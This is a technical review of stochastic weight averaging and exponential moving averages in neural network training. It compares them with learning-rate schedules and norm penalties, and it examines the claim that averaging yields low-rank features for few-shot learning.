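Averaging at a learning rate of 0.1 removes about as much noise as lowering the rate to 0.01. Once the rate has fallen to 0.001, there is little noise left for averaging to remove. The mean is 3 in every case, so neither averaging nor a lower learning rate changes which solution SGD approaches, whereas the penalty does.

The resemblance to a falling learning rate goes beyond quadratic losses. Suppose that SGD starts at w₀ and takes four steps with gradients g₁ to g₄. The first gradient affects all four of the resulting weight vectors, and the last affects only one. Their average is therefore

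w₀ − η(g₁ + 0.75g₂ + 0.5g₃ + 0.25g₄)

The same gradients would lead to this point if the learning rate fell in equal steps from η to η/4. In a real run with a falling rate, however, SGD would compute the later gradients at different weights, so the results can differ.

If noise removal were the whole explanation, a run that ended with a low enough learning rate would already have the benefit of averaging, and averaging would not produce a simpler function than ordinary training does. To distinguish regularisation from noise removal, an experiment therefore needs to compare the averaged weights with the final weights of a run whose learning rate falls, as well as with those of a high-rate run.

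Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, analyse how averaging removes noise from many weights at once. They model late training as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise keeps moving the weights away from a minimum while the gradient pulls them back in proportion to their distance from it. For a classifier that fits its data well, the noise covariance is close to the Hessian. Averaging for a time T (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) then divides the excess loss in a direction of curvature a by about aT/2, provided that aT is large. For example, if a = 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, averaging over 200 steps gives T = 20 and reduces the excess loss about tenfold. Averaging has almost no effect in directions where aT is much smaller than 1.

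If the weights are collected far enough apart in training that their noise is independent, averaging n sets of them divides the excess loss by n. In both cases the minimum stays where it was.

Huang and colleagues also cite an empirical reassessment of SWA by Guo and colleagues, who found that its benefit depends heavily on how well SGD has converged before averaging starts. Guo and colleagues attributed the benefit mainly to lower variance. SWA reduces accuracy on some graph and text classification tasks.

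### Central points and flat points

Izmailov and colleagues explained their results by proposing that SGD travels around the edge of a region of good weights and that averaging moves the weights to its centre. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) describes the motivation for SWA in the same way.

Noise around an ordinary minimum is enough to make SWA's solution more central than SGD's. Suppose a network has a million weights and each varies independently around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.01. The typical distance from the minimum is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, and SGD has practically no chance of coming much closer, because a million weights would all have to be unusually close to their best values at once. The average of 25 independent sets of weights is only about 2 away. The evidence that SWA finds a more central point therefore does not distinguish the geometric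 explanation from noise removal.

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show whether averaging finds flatter solutions. Izmailov and colleagues moved away from the SGD and SWA solutions of a ResNet-164 in ten random directions and found that both training loss and test error rose more slowly around the SWA solution. On the line connecting the two solutions, the SGD solution lay close to a steep rise in the loss. The SWA solution had a slightly higher training loss, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower. They found no barrier between the solutions, so SWA had reached a different part of the same basin.

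*Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) showed how this can happen if the loss rises steeply on one side of a minimum and gently on the other. For example, a single weight w might have a training loss of w for positive values and −10w for negative ones, which puts the minimum at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, a step from −0.05 leads to 0.95, because the slope there is steep. The next ten steps lead back through 0.85, 0.75 and so on to −0.05, and the cycle repeats. The average of the 11 positions in the cycle is 0.45, which is on the gentle side.

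That shift can improve test results even though it raises the training loss. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but lies 0.4 to the left or right with equal probability. The table gives the two losses at three positions.

| Position | Training loss | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum, 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Average at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
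| Average at a learning rate of 0.01, 0.045 | 0.045 | 2.0 |

The expected loss at 0 is high because it is possible to end up on the steep side. Lowering the learning rate moves the average back towards the minimum and loses most of the improvement, so averaging at a high rate is not equivalent to lowering the rate here.

He and colleagues proved a more general version. If the slope is at most p on the gentle side and at least cp on the steep side, moving a suitable distance l towards the gentle side lowers the expected test loss by at least (c − 1)lp/2, minus an error. The error depends on how well a random shift describes the difference between training and test loss. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, they found a direction in which the slopes differed by a factor of 15. In another direction, shifting the test loss curve by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between it and the training loss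 curve from 0.22 to 0.03.

They found asymmetric directions in every network they trained, and batch normalisation seemed to be a major cause. The result also weakens the evidence from plots of flatness. The same asymmetric valley can look wider from one point than from another because the first point is further from the steep side.

### The shift as a penalty on curvature

Hu and colleagues regard the same kind of shift as a defect. Their example is the smooth loss

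w²/2 + k(sin w − w), with k between 0 and 1

The loss has its minimum at w = 0 and rises more gently on the positive side. For k = 0.5, its slope is 0.77 at w = 1 and −1.23 at w = −1. At a constant learning rate, the SGD iterates provably have a positive mean, so their average misses the minimum however many are included. With noise of standard deviation 1, the mean is about 0.013 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.0013 at a rate of 0.01.

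We can write this shift as a penalty. Once SGD at a constant rate has settled into a steady pattern, its average step is zero, so the slope averaged over its positions must also be zero. If the positions have mean m and a small variance s², expanding the slope around m gives approximately

L′(m) + (s²/2)L‴(m) = 0

This is the condition for a minimum of L(w) + (s²/2)L″(w), with s² held fixed. The mean therefore lies near the minimum of the original loss plus a penalty of strength s²/2 on its curvature L″. In Hu and colleagues' example, that strength is about 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1. With many weights, the penalty adds up the curvature in all directions, and directions in which the iterates vary more count for more.

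An average of late iterates can resemble the minimum of a penalised loss. If the iterates varied equally in all directions, the penalty would be proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which Gatmiry and colleagues connected to the nuclear norm in deep linear networks. SWA might therefore lead to low-rank solutions, but this argument is fragile because SGD noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments such noise led to sharper solutions. The noise also disappears if the network fits every training example exactly.

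This penalty, a bias towards low curvature, comes from running SGD at a high learning rate rather than from averaging. The individual iterates have the same mean as their average, so averaging only removes the scatter around that mean. Engineers set the penalty's strength through the learning rate and batch size instead of through λ.

He and colleagues provide some evidence that the shift matters in real networks. They continued training SWA solutions for CIFAR-100 at a small learning rate. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

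| Network | Training, SWA | Training, after small steps | Test, SWA | Test, after small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98 | 97.52 | 78.94 | 78.29 |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48 | 99.12 | 80.69 | 76.56 |

Small steps improved the fit to the training data but reduced test accuracy. If SWA had only removed noise around the training minimum, there would have been little left to fit. SWA therefore acted as a regulariser, in that it lowered training accuracy somewhat and raised test accuracy. But ordinary early stopping does the same, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two effects. The drop of 4.13 points for ResNet-164 is probably also unusual, because Izmailov and colleagues reached 78.49% with the same type of network and ordinary SGD.

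Noise removal still accounts for most of the gain from averaging at a high learning rate. In one run, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant rate of 0.05. The individual networks stayed at around 65% accuracy, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards gave 81.7%. Ordinary training with a falling rate reached 80.82% in 200 epochs, so it achieved about 16 of the 17 points gained by averaging. The remaining 0.9 points could come from the shift towards flatter regions of the loss surface or from the longer run.

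### Averaging against learning-rate schedules

In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging against strong baselines on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. The tasks include translation, speech recognition, image classification and ad-click prediction. The researchers used an EMA and LAWA, which averages the most recent saved sets of weights equally. In most experiments they left the training run unchanged, including its weight decay and cosine learning-rate schedule.

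On average, LAWA and the EMA reached the benchmark's target scores in about 78% of the steps needed without averaging. Training on the whole set of tasks took an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with LAWA and 540 with the EMA. The best averaging window was about 1% of the planned run, though a broad range worked on most tasks. Shorter windows left too much noise, and longer ones included outdated weights. Averaging also saved steps at every learning rate tested and with Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser.

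The improvement in the best score reached within a fixed number of steps was much smaller. In click prediction, for example, the loss on held-out data fell from 0.1237 to 0.1235. Only translation showed a notable gain. Partway through training, the averaged weights performed about as well as those from a shorter run whose learning rate had already fallen, which explains why averaging reached the targets sooner.

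In a more direct test, Ajroldi and colleagues trained a speech-recognition model with a learning rate that stayed constant, fell to half its peak, or fell to zero. Averaging helped substantially when the rate stayed constant or fell only to half its peak, but almost not at all when it fell to zero. This result matches the quadratic model's prediction and is strong evidence that averaging and a falling rate mostly provide the same benefit.

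But averaging did not fully replace the schedule. When Ajroldi and colleagues used averaging alone, results were worse on every task except medical image reconstruction, where scores varied widely between runs. On two tasks the averaged weights still reached the target, but later than with a schedule. Using both gave the best results.

These experiments agree poorly with the large gains in the original SWA paper. One likely reason is that Izmailov and colleagues raised or held the learning rate before averaging, whereas Ajroldi and colleagues mostly averaged runs in which it was falling. Image classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs on small datasets are also more prone to overfitting.

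### Language models without a falling learning rate

A cosine schedule requires engineers to choose the length of a training run in advance. If averaging can replace the final decay in the learning rate, they can stop or extend training at any time. The growing-window experiments by Meterez and colleagues are the most careful test of this idea for language models.

The half-life of an exponential moving average (EMA) is the age at which weights count half as much as the newest ones. Of the five half-lives tested, 4% of the elapsed steps worked best. One run was enough to compare them all because it maintained a separate average for each alongside the network.

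Meterez and colleagues started with 20 tokens per weight and chose the other settings at four times that amount. With these settings, weight averaging with a constant learning rate gave the 150-million-weight model a loss at most 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run of the same length, up to 32 times the starting amount. For the 300-million-weight model, it gave a lower loss than cosine at every length tested from 4 to 16 times the starting amount.

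They also tested the noise explanation directly by raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 sequences for the smaller model. Larger batches contain less noise, so lowering the learning rate should remove less of it and mainly slow training. As predicted, a constant learning rate with averaging was generally better than the cosine schedule at all but the shortest length. None of these runs used weight decay, so they don't show whether averaging can replace it.

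It is unclear why averaging alone was enough here but not on AlgoPerf. The growing window cannot explain the difference at the end of a run, because a fixed window of the right length would do equally well at that point. Meterez and colleagues tuned the learning rate for constant-rate training, whereas Ajroldi and colleagues mostly started from settings that others had tuned with a schedule. The tasks were also very different.

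Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, applied the same kind of average to a larger model of a different type, a flow language model with 3.7 billion weights that generates text by gradually turning random noise into tokens. They trained it on 4 trillion tokens without lowering the learning rate, then computed an EMA from weights saved every 20 billion tokens. The EMA's half-life was 1% of the run, or only two saved sets of weights.

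Even this coarse average lowered the loss on held-out text from 1.006 to 0.968. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests rose from 41.8% to 43.4%, where guessing would give 37.5%. Most of the increase came from one test of school science questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.4% to 42.6%. Accuracy barely changed on three of the other tests and did not change on another. Oba and colleagues did not train a version with a falling learning rate, which might have produced the same gain.

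Weight averaging can be combined with learning rate decay. Ajroldi and colleagues note that DeepSeek kept an EMA of the weights while training its V3 model and also lowered the learning rate.

### Diffusion models and schedule-free training

Diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, are commonly trained with a constant learning rate and an EMA. Hu and colleagues asked whether this is the best choice for a model with 675 million weights trained on ImageNet. They measured image quality by FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores indicating better quality.

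One alternative was Schedule-Free, a method by Defazio and colleagues in which the average influences training. It keeps a fast set of weights z and their running average x. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point between the two,

y = (1 − β)z + βx

and uses it to update z at a constant rate. SWA and an ordinary EMA leave the path of training unchanged, but here the gradients come from a less noisy point. The table gives FID after 400,000 steps. In the two runs with a falling rate, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its value over the last 40,000 steps.

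| Training method | FID |
|---|---|
| Falling rate, no average | 9.49 |
| Constant rate with EMA | 9.21 |
| Falling rate with EMA | 9.12 |
| Schedule-Free | 9.05 |

At a constant learning rate, FID was 1.8 to 4.4 points worse without an EMA than with one. Either an EMA or a falling rate therefore gave most of the benefit, as the noise explanation predicts. The EMA still improved the run with a falling rate by 0.37 points, so the falling rate alone had not provided all the useful noise reduction. It also mattered when the rate began to fall. At one of five starting points, the falling rate was slightly worse than the constant rate when both used an EMA.

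Of the three methods that averaged weights, the falling learning rate with an EMA produced the most stable weights but not the best images. Hu and colleagues continued the runs for another 5,000 steps, holding the falling-rate run at its final low rate. Its loss did not improve further, while the other two kept improving. After 800,000 steps, Schedule-Free had an FID of 1.87 and the constant rate with an EMA had 2.08, measured on a larger sample of images than in the table.

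Schedule-Free, which feeds the weight average back into training, used a learning rate four times as high as the other methods. AdamW became unstable at that rate after about 219,000 steps, so the feedback allowed a rate that ordinary training could not sustain.

The averaging settings are fairly consistent across these experiments. Hu and colleagues used β = 0.9999, which gives a half-life of about 6,900 steps, or 1.7% of a 400,000-step run. The half-lives in the two language-model studies were 1% and 4% of the run, and the best window on AlgoPerf was about 1%.

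## The evidence that averaging yields low-rank features

Cancelling noise accounts for most of the benefit of averaging, but it gives no reason to expect low-rank features. Chen and Lee claim that averaging produces them, and their case against norm penalties depends on this claim. They object that some penalties require a lot of computation, some fit poorly with standard SGD, and their strength is hard to choose. They present stochastic weight averaging (SWA) as a way to get low rank while avoiding these problems, and argue that its own settings hardly need tuning.

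Chen and Lee's evidence comes from few-shot learning. They pool the data from all training tasks, train one network on it with SGD, run SWA, and then freeze everything except the top layer, which they replace for each new task. A typical test task has five unseen classes, with one or five labelled images of each. With so few examples, the new layer can easily rely on features that differ between the classes by chance. This is less likely if the features vary in only a few directions. They cite theoretical work by Saunshi and colleagues (2021), according to which low-rank features reduce the number of examples a new task needs.

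### From a flat valley to the features

Chen and Lee give the following argument for why averaging should lower the rank:

1. Once SGD has settled in a basin of the loss, averaging moves the weights towards the flat side of the valley.
2. At a flat minimum, the Hessian has many small eigenvalues, which are its curvatures along the principal directions.
3. If the network fits its data well, the Hessian is close to the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the network's output.
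4. The Gauss–Newton matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares training examples by how the output for each one responds to changes in the weights.
5. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are distributed much like those of the conjugate kernel, which compares training examples by their features.

They conjecture that SWA could make the singular values of the features decay faster, and say that the connection needs further research.

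He and colleagues proved the move to the flat side only for a loss with a single weight and a learning rate that is not too small. Their evidence for deep networks is experimental. A gentle slope is also different from low curvature. In the earlier example of a valley with slopes of 1 and −10, the second derivative is zero on both sides, so moving to the gentle side does not change the Hessian.

The Gauss–Newton step is an approximation that becomes exact in one case. For a network with one output f, a target y and the loss ½(f − y)², the Hessian is the average over the training examples of

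∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The first term gives the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second vanishes when every output equals its target.

The step to the tangent kernel is a theorem. Let J be the matrix with one row ∇fᵀ for each of the n examples. The Gauss–Newton matrix is JᵀJ/n and the tangent kernel is JJᵀ. The nonzero eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are the squared singular values of J, and those of the Gauss–Newton matrix are the same values divided by n.

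Part of the last step is exact. If the top layer computes w·h(x) from the features h(x), the derivative of the output with respect to w is h(x). The tangent kernel is therefore ΦΦᵀ, where Φ is the feature matrix, plus a contribution from the earlier layers. ΦΦᵀ is the conjugate kernel, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the features. But Chen and Lee have only observed, not proved, that the tangent kernel has similar eigenvalues. In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang (2020) prove that in very wide networks with random weights, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel follow those of a weighted sum of the conjugate kernels of all layers, not just the last. For trained networks, they ran only small simulations, in which both kernels developed a few large eigenvalues whose eigenvectors predicted the labels.

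### Flatness limits the size of features, not their rank

Even if every step held exactly, it would not follow that averaging yields low-rank features. Features have low effective rank if most of their singular values are small compared with the largest, but flatness only means that the Hessian's eigenvalues are small in absolute terms.

Part of the argument can be proved. The earlier layers can only raise the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, so each eigenvalue of the conjugate kernel is at most as large as the corresponding eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. With squared error and a perfect fit, a flat minimum therefore has features with a small Frobenius norm, although their effective rank can still be high.

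The toy network with W₁ = diag(3,1) shows how. It maps the inputs (1,−1) and (−1,1) to the features (3,0) and (0,1). Its single output is the sum of the two features, so it fits the targets 3 and 1 exactly. The conjugate kernel is diag(9,1). The first layer adds 2 to each eigenvalue, because the derivative of the output with respect to the active unit's incoming weights is the input, whose squared length is 2. The tangent kernel is therefore diag(11,3).

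Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. The first eigenvalue becomes 9c² + 2/c², which is lowest, at 8.49, when c is 0.69. When the second unit is rescaled the same way, the second eigenvalue is lowest, at 2.83, when that unit's factor is 1.19.

| Network | Singular values of the features | Frobenius norm of the features | Sum of tangent-kernel eigenvalues | Effective rank of the features |
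|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | 3.16 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Flattest rescaling | 2.06 and 1.19 | 2.38 | 11.3 | 1.93 |

The flatter network has smaller features but a higher effective rank, so flatness does not imply lower rank. This comparison does not show that SWA raises the rank in real networks.

The connection is weaker still for classification, where a network can become much flatter without its features changing. Chen and Lee trained their classifiers with cross-entropy. With two classes, the Gauss–Newton matrix for this loss weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. For p = 0.9 the weight is 0.09. Multiplying the top layer by five leaves the features unchanged but raises p to 0.99998, which lowers the weight to 0.000017. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to the earlier layers' parameters become five times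 as large, but the curvature in those parameters still falls by a factor of about 200.

### Singular values and few-shot accuracy

The direct evidence for low rank is a plot of the features' singular values, each divided by the largest. Chen and Lee computed the features of images from unseen classes, with and without SWA, and found that the values decayed faster with SWA. Using unseen classes was sensible because the last hidden layer's features for the training classes tend towards a rank equal to the number of classes anyway. But none of the paper's tables reports a rank, so it is hard to judge how large or consistent the effect is. The score they use alongside the plot does not settle this, because it can rise even when the decay becomes faster.

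There is much more evidence on accuracy. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly in tasks with five classes. The first four rows are for ResNet-12, a 12-layer image classifier. The last row is for a wide ResNet trained on miniImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and tested on distinguishing bird species.

| Dataset | One example per class, no SWA | With SWA | Five examples per class, no SWA | With SWA |
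|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 62.27 | 67.18 | 80.23 | 83.81 |
| tieredImageNet | 70.03 | 71.58 | 84.42 | 86.87 |
| CIFAR-FS | 71.4 | 74.0 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| FC100 | 42.5 | 45.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| miniImageNet to birds | 43.68 | 46.98 | 63.86 | 66.92 |

The margins of error are between 0.4 and 0.9 points, so most of these gains are too large to be chance. SWA also improved other few-shot methods on miniImageNet. With one example per class, it added 3.1 points to prototypical networks, which compare an image with the average features of each class, but only 0.7 points to matching networks, which compare the image with individual examples.

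The regression results are less clear. On sine waves with ten examples each, the mean squared error fell from 0.023 to 0.016, but the margins of error, 0.016 and 0.008, overlap. On estimating head pose from photographs, the error fell from 0.033 to 0.027, again with overlapping margins. The activation function mattered far more on the sine waves. In the appendix, the error with SWA is 0.16 for ReLU and 0.018 for tanh, a smooth alternative.

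### Averaging or a hundred more epochs?

The networks in the accuracy table differ in more than averaging. Chen and Lee trained the classifiers for 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate in three steps from 0.05 to 0.00005. They then ran SWA for another 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.02, 400 times the final rate of ordinary training. The networks with SWA therefore had twice as much training as the others, whose learning rate was never raised again.

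Chen and Lee report no run with the same extra training but no averaging. One useful control would train a network for 200 epochs with a falling learning rate. Another would repeat the 100 epochs at 0.02 and then lower the rate instead of averaging. The second is especially important because a falling learning rate gives most of the benefit of averaging in other experiments.

Measuring rank requires these controls too. In one set of experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with a large initial learning rate. The rank of the features at an intermediate layer dropped suddenly at the start of training, then rose gradually, and they traced this pattern to the learning rate. Returning to a high learning rate might therefore lower the rank without any averaging. Longer training could also lower it, because features of the same class tend to become more alike late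 in training.

The regression experiments have similar problems. In the sine-wave experiment, SWA added a quarter more training steps and raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05. The head-pose experiment is the least affected, but its gain is also one of the least certain. It added only 25 epochs of SWA after 300 of ordinary training and kept the learning rate at 0.01.

Chen and Lee also report no comparison of SWA with a nuclear, spectral or Frobenius penalty. They trained the classifiers with weight decay of 0.0001, so in those experiments SWA was used on top of a Frobenius penalty. They describe SWA as adding little computation. The averaging itself does add little, but their procedure doubled the number of epochs, while the nuclear penalty in SLORR added only a few percent to training time. SWA might not have needed so many epochs, since Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy without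 lengthening training.

The claim that SWA needs little tuning has better support. Chen and Lee varied its learning rate and number of epochs for ResNet-12 on miniImageNet and for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-FS. Accuracy stayed above that of ordinary SGD for any reasonable learning rate and did not fall after many epochs. They also used the same settings for the bird task as for miniImageNet. However, *Some Best Practices in Operator Learning* (2024) found that the learning rate mattered when it tested SWA on networks that learn to solve differential equations. SWA improved accuracy at the original learning rate or a tenth of it, but made results worse at much higher rates.

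An exponential moving average (EMA) was more sensitive. The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-12 on miniImageNet.

| Averaging | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.27 | 80.23 |
| EMA, factor 0.9 | 66.03 | 82.90 |
| EMA, factor 0.99 | 66.05 | 82.98 |
| EMA, factor 0.999 | 62.49 | 80.73 |
| SWA | 67.18 | 83.81 |

If Chen and Lee updated the EMA once per epoch, as they did for SWA, the average with a decay of 0.999 would still consist of 90% starting weights after 100 epochs, which would explain its poor result.

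The method also required choosing a penalty strength. For classification, a grid search on validation tasks set the strength of the penalty on the new top layer. Each candidate strength requires refitting only that layer, so the search takes far less computation than tuning a penalty on the whole network.

### A firmer link, from flatness to the Jacobian

Flatness has a firmer connection to the size of the input-output Jacobian than to the rank of the features. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended an earlier result by Ma and Ying. For squared error and a perfect fit, they proved that

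average of ‖J(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × √(average of 1/‖x‖²) × √(trace of the Hessian)

where J(x) is now the input-output Jacobian and the averages are over the training examples. Up to the first factor, which depends on the first layer's weights, a flat minimum therefore limits how sensitive the output can be. In the toy network with a single output, the average norm is 2. The bound is 5.6 for the original weights and 3.5 for the flattest rescaling, so it can be loose.

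In VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness and the Jacobian norm fell together once the training loss was very low. Higher learning rates and smaller mini-batches lowered both. Across 181 published vision transformers, flatter networks also tended to be less sensitive, but only after Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown adjusted both measures for scale. Some model families did not fit the trend.

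They found no such link for rank. They measured how evenly the output's response is spread over different directions. Like effective rank, this measure ignores overall scale, which they say is why sharpness alone cannot bound it. In their experiments, it fell while the networks were learning to fit the data and then behaved unpredictably. They also derived a bound on how sensitive the last hidden layer is to the input, but the bound is uninformative if the layer has more features than there are classes (64 in miniImageNet's training set).

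MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, proposed a broader link between sharpness and the size of the Jacobian, meant to hold throughout training and for cross-entropy as well. They start from the observation that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian closely follow those of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the derivatives of that layer's output with respect to its own weights, the Jacobians of all later layers, and the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's output. If the Jacobians grow, the sum should usually grow too, so lower sharpness should go with a smaller Jacobian. They call this an ansatz, or working assumption, and acknowledge that they have not proved it.

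They also looked for cases where the link breaks, and found one for each part of the sum:

- **The curvature of the loss.** A ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy but no weight decay ended with almost no sharpness and a relatively large Jacobian. As the outputs grow, the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes, as in the example with the enlarged top layer.
- **The derivatives with respect to the weights.** In small networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, halving the inputs made the Jacobian grow more but the sharpness grow less. Smaller inputs lead to smaller features, and these determine the derivatives with respect to the next layer's weights.
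- **The first layer's Jacobian, which is missing from the sum.** They trained networks with bell-shaped activation functions to pass through eight points. Smooth fits had an average Jacobian norm of 84, compared with 327 for jagged ones, yet their average sharpness was higher, at about 18,400 compared with 13,500. The results varied widely over the ten runs.

The first of these cases is a warning for Chen and Lee's experiments, which also used cross-entropy, though with some weight decay.

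If averaging does find flatter points, these results suggest that it acts more like a penalty on the Jacobian norm than a penalty on rank. But neither paper compared averaged with unaveraged weights, and little later work seems to measure either quantity under SWA or EMA. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that averaging noisy weights leads to more general representations and makes networks more robust to wrong labels, but representations can be more general without having lower rank.

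### When low-rank features harm transfer

In some areas of machine learning, low-rank features are a sign of failure. Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for example by training it to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. The network can do this trivially by giving every image nearly the same features. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) describes such collapse into a few dimensions as a central failure mode of these systems and uses effective rank to detect it. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) discusses several measures of feature quality developed for the same problem, including one based on effective rank.

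Here an explicit regulariser may serve the opposite purpose to the one Chen and Lee intend. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), networks trained only to match pairs of images kept a low effective rank. Adding a penalty usually kept the rank higher, but it failed in one setup because the penalty's gradient was too weak relative to the main loss's.

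The effect of lower rank on transfer depends on which directions the features lose. If a new task depends on the second feature in diag(3,1), replacing the matrix with diag(3,0) makes that task impossible, however few examples a simpler top layer would need. Supervised training on many classes may preserve more of what a related task requires. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that features from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) had lower rank and also transferred better between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

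Low rank itself did not seem to be responsible for SAM's improvement. On a task that matches photographs with captions, forcing the last layer's features through a narrow linear layer changed one retrieval error from 23.3% to 22.7% and the other from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered the same errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. A similar test in few-shot learning would show whether the gains from SWA depend on low rank.

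## Experiments that swap a training procedure for a penalty

The most direct test of Chen and Lee's claim would be to remove a norm penalty, average the weights instead and compare the results. A complete test needs four training runs: one with neither regulariser, one with each alone, and one with both. For example, if accuracy were 90% with neither, 94% with the penalty, 93% with averaging and 94% with both, averaging would achieve 75% of the penalty's gain but add nothing when combined with it. That would suggest that the two regularisers do much the same thing. If the run with both reached 97% instead, their effects would be additive.

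Most published swap experiments test whether a penalty can replace a training procedure. They are still relevant because a procedure that closely matches a penalty could also replace that penalty.

### Replacing small mini-batches

Networks trained with small mini-batches often do better on new data than those trained with large ones. One explanation is that training with a finite learning rate implicitly penalises mini-batch gradients. If so, adding such a penalty explicitly to large-batch training should recover the lost accuracy.

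Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested this on ResNet-18 with mini-batches of 128 and 5,120 examples. They divided each large batch into 40 micro-batches M of 128 examples and minimised

L_B(w) + λ × the average of ‖∇L_M(w)‖² over the micro-batches

Dividing the batch into micro-batches matters because opposing gradients cancel in a large batch. If two micro-batches have gradients of 1 and −1, the average squared gradient norm is 1, but the gradient of the combined batch is zero.

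A second penalty, on the Fisher trace, uses the same formula but with labels sampled from the network's predictions. Novack and colleagues also tried two penalties on the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the network's weights rather than the inputs. One treats all classes equally, and the other weights them randomly. They tuned the learning rate and λ separately for each method. The table gives test accuracy in percent. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

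| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large, gradient-norm penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large, Fisher-trace penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large, Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |
| Large, Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

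The gradient-norm penalty eliminated 72% to 85% of the difference in accuracy between large-batch and small-batch training. The Fisher-trace penalty eliminated 77% of it on CIFAR-10 and all of it on the other datasets. The Jacobian penalties eliminated about half of it on SVHN and a fifth on CIFAR-10, but lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

The gradient of the loss is the Jacobian multiplied by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. With two classes, the squared length of those derivatives is 2,500 times as large when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 as when it gives it 0.99. The gradient-norm penalty therefore acts mostly on examples that the network has not yet learned, while the Jacobian penalties do not weight examples this way. Novack and colleagues suspect that this weighting is crucial. Their results leave open whether a penalty on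 the input-output Jacobian could replace small batches.

How well the successful penalties work also depends on the micro-batch size. With micro-batches of 2,560 examples, the gradient-norm penalty reached 64.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100, worse than large-batch training with no penalty.

Novack and colleagues warn against relying on CIFAR-10 alone. Giving every large-batch step the same length raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.10%, almost the small-batch result. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached only 66.83%, compared with 71.21% for small batches in the same experiments. Testing weight averaging on only one small dataset could be misleading in the same way.

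The main experiments used no weight decay. When Novack and colleagues added it on CIFAR-100, along with momentum and a falling learning rate, training reached 72.59% accuracy with small batches, 67.47% with large batches, and 72.53% with large batches and the Fisher-trace penalty. Small-batch noise therefore still had a benefit that weight decay did not provide.

### Training without mini-batch noise

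In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) went further and computed every gradient on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They set the gradient penalty to the strength theory predicts for SGD, a quarter of the learning rate, and computed it over fixed blocks of 32 images. The table shows how the accuracy of ResNet-18 changed as they modified the training.

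| Training | Passes over the data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, mini-batches of 128 | 300 | 95.70 |
| Full batch | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same with the penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, here 0.25. Together with longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule, it closed 91% of the gap to SGD. These changes brought the training loss to a similar level to SGD's, so most of the gap had been an optimisation problem. Adding the penalty closed the rest, whereas doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly reduced accuracy, to 93.75%.

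The abstract states that explicit regularisation can "completely" replace the implicit regularisation of SGD. This is fair for the last two points of accuracy, but the penalty alone would not have fixed full-batch training. In a fourth run, adding the penalty to ordinary SGD gave 95.81%, a difference within the random variation between runs. This supports the idea that SGD already has the effect of the penalty.

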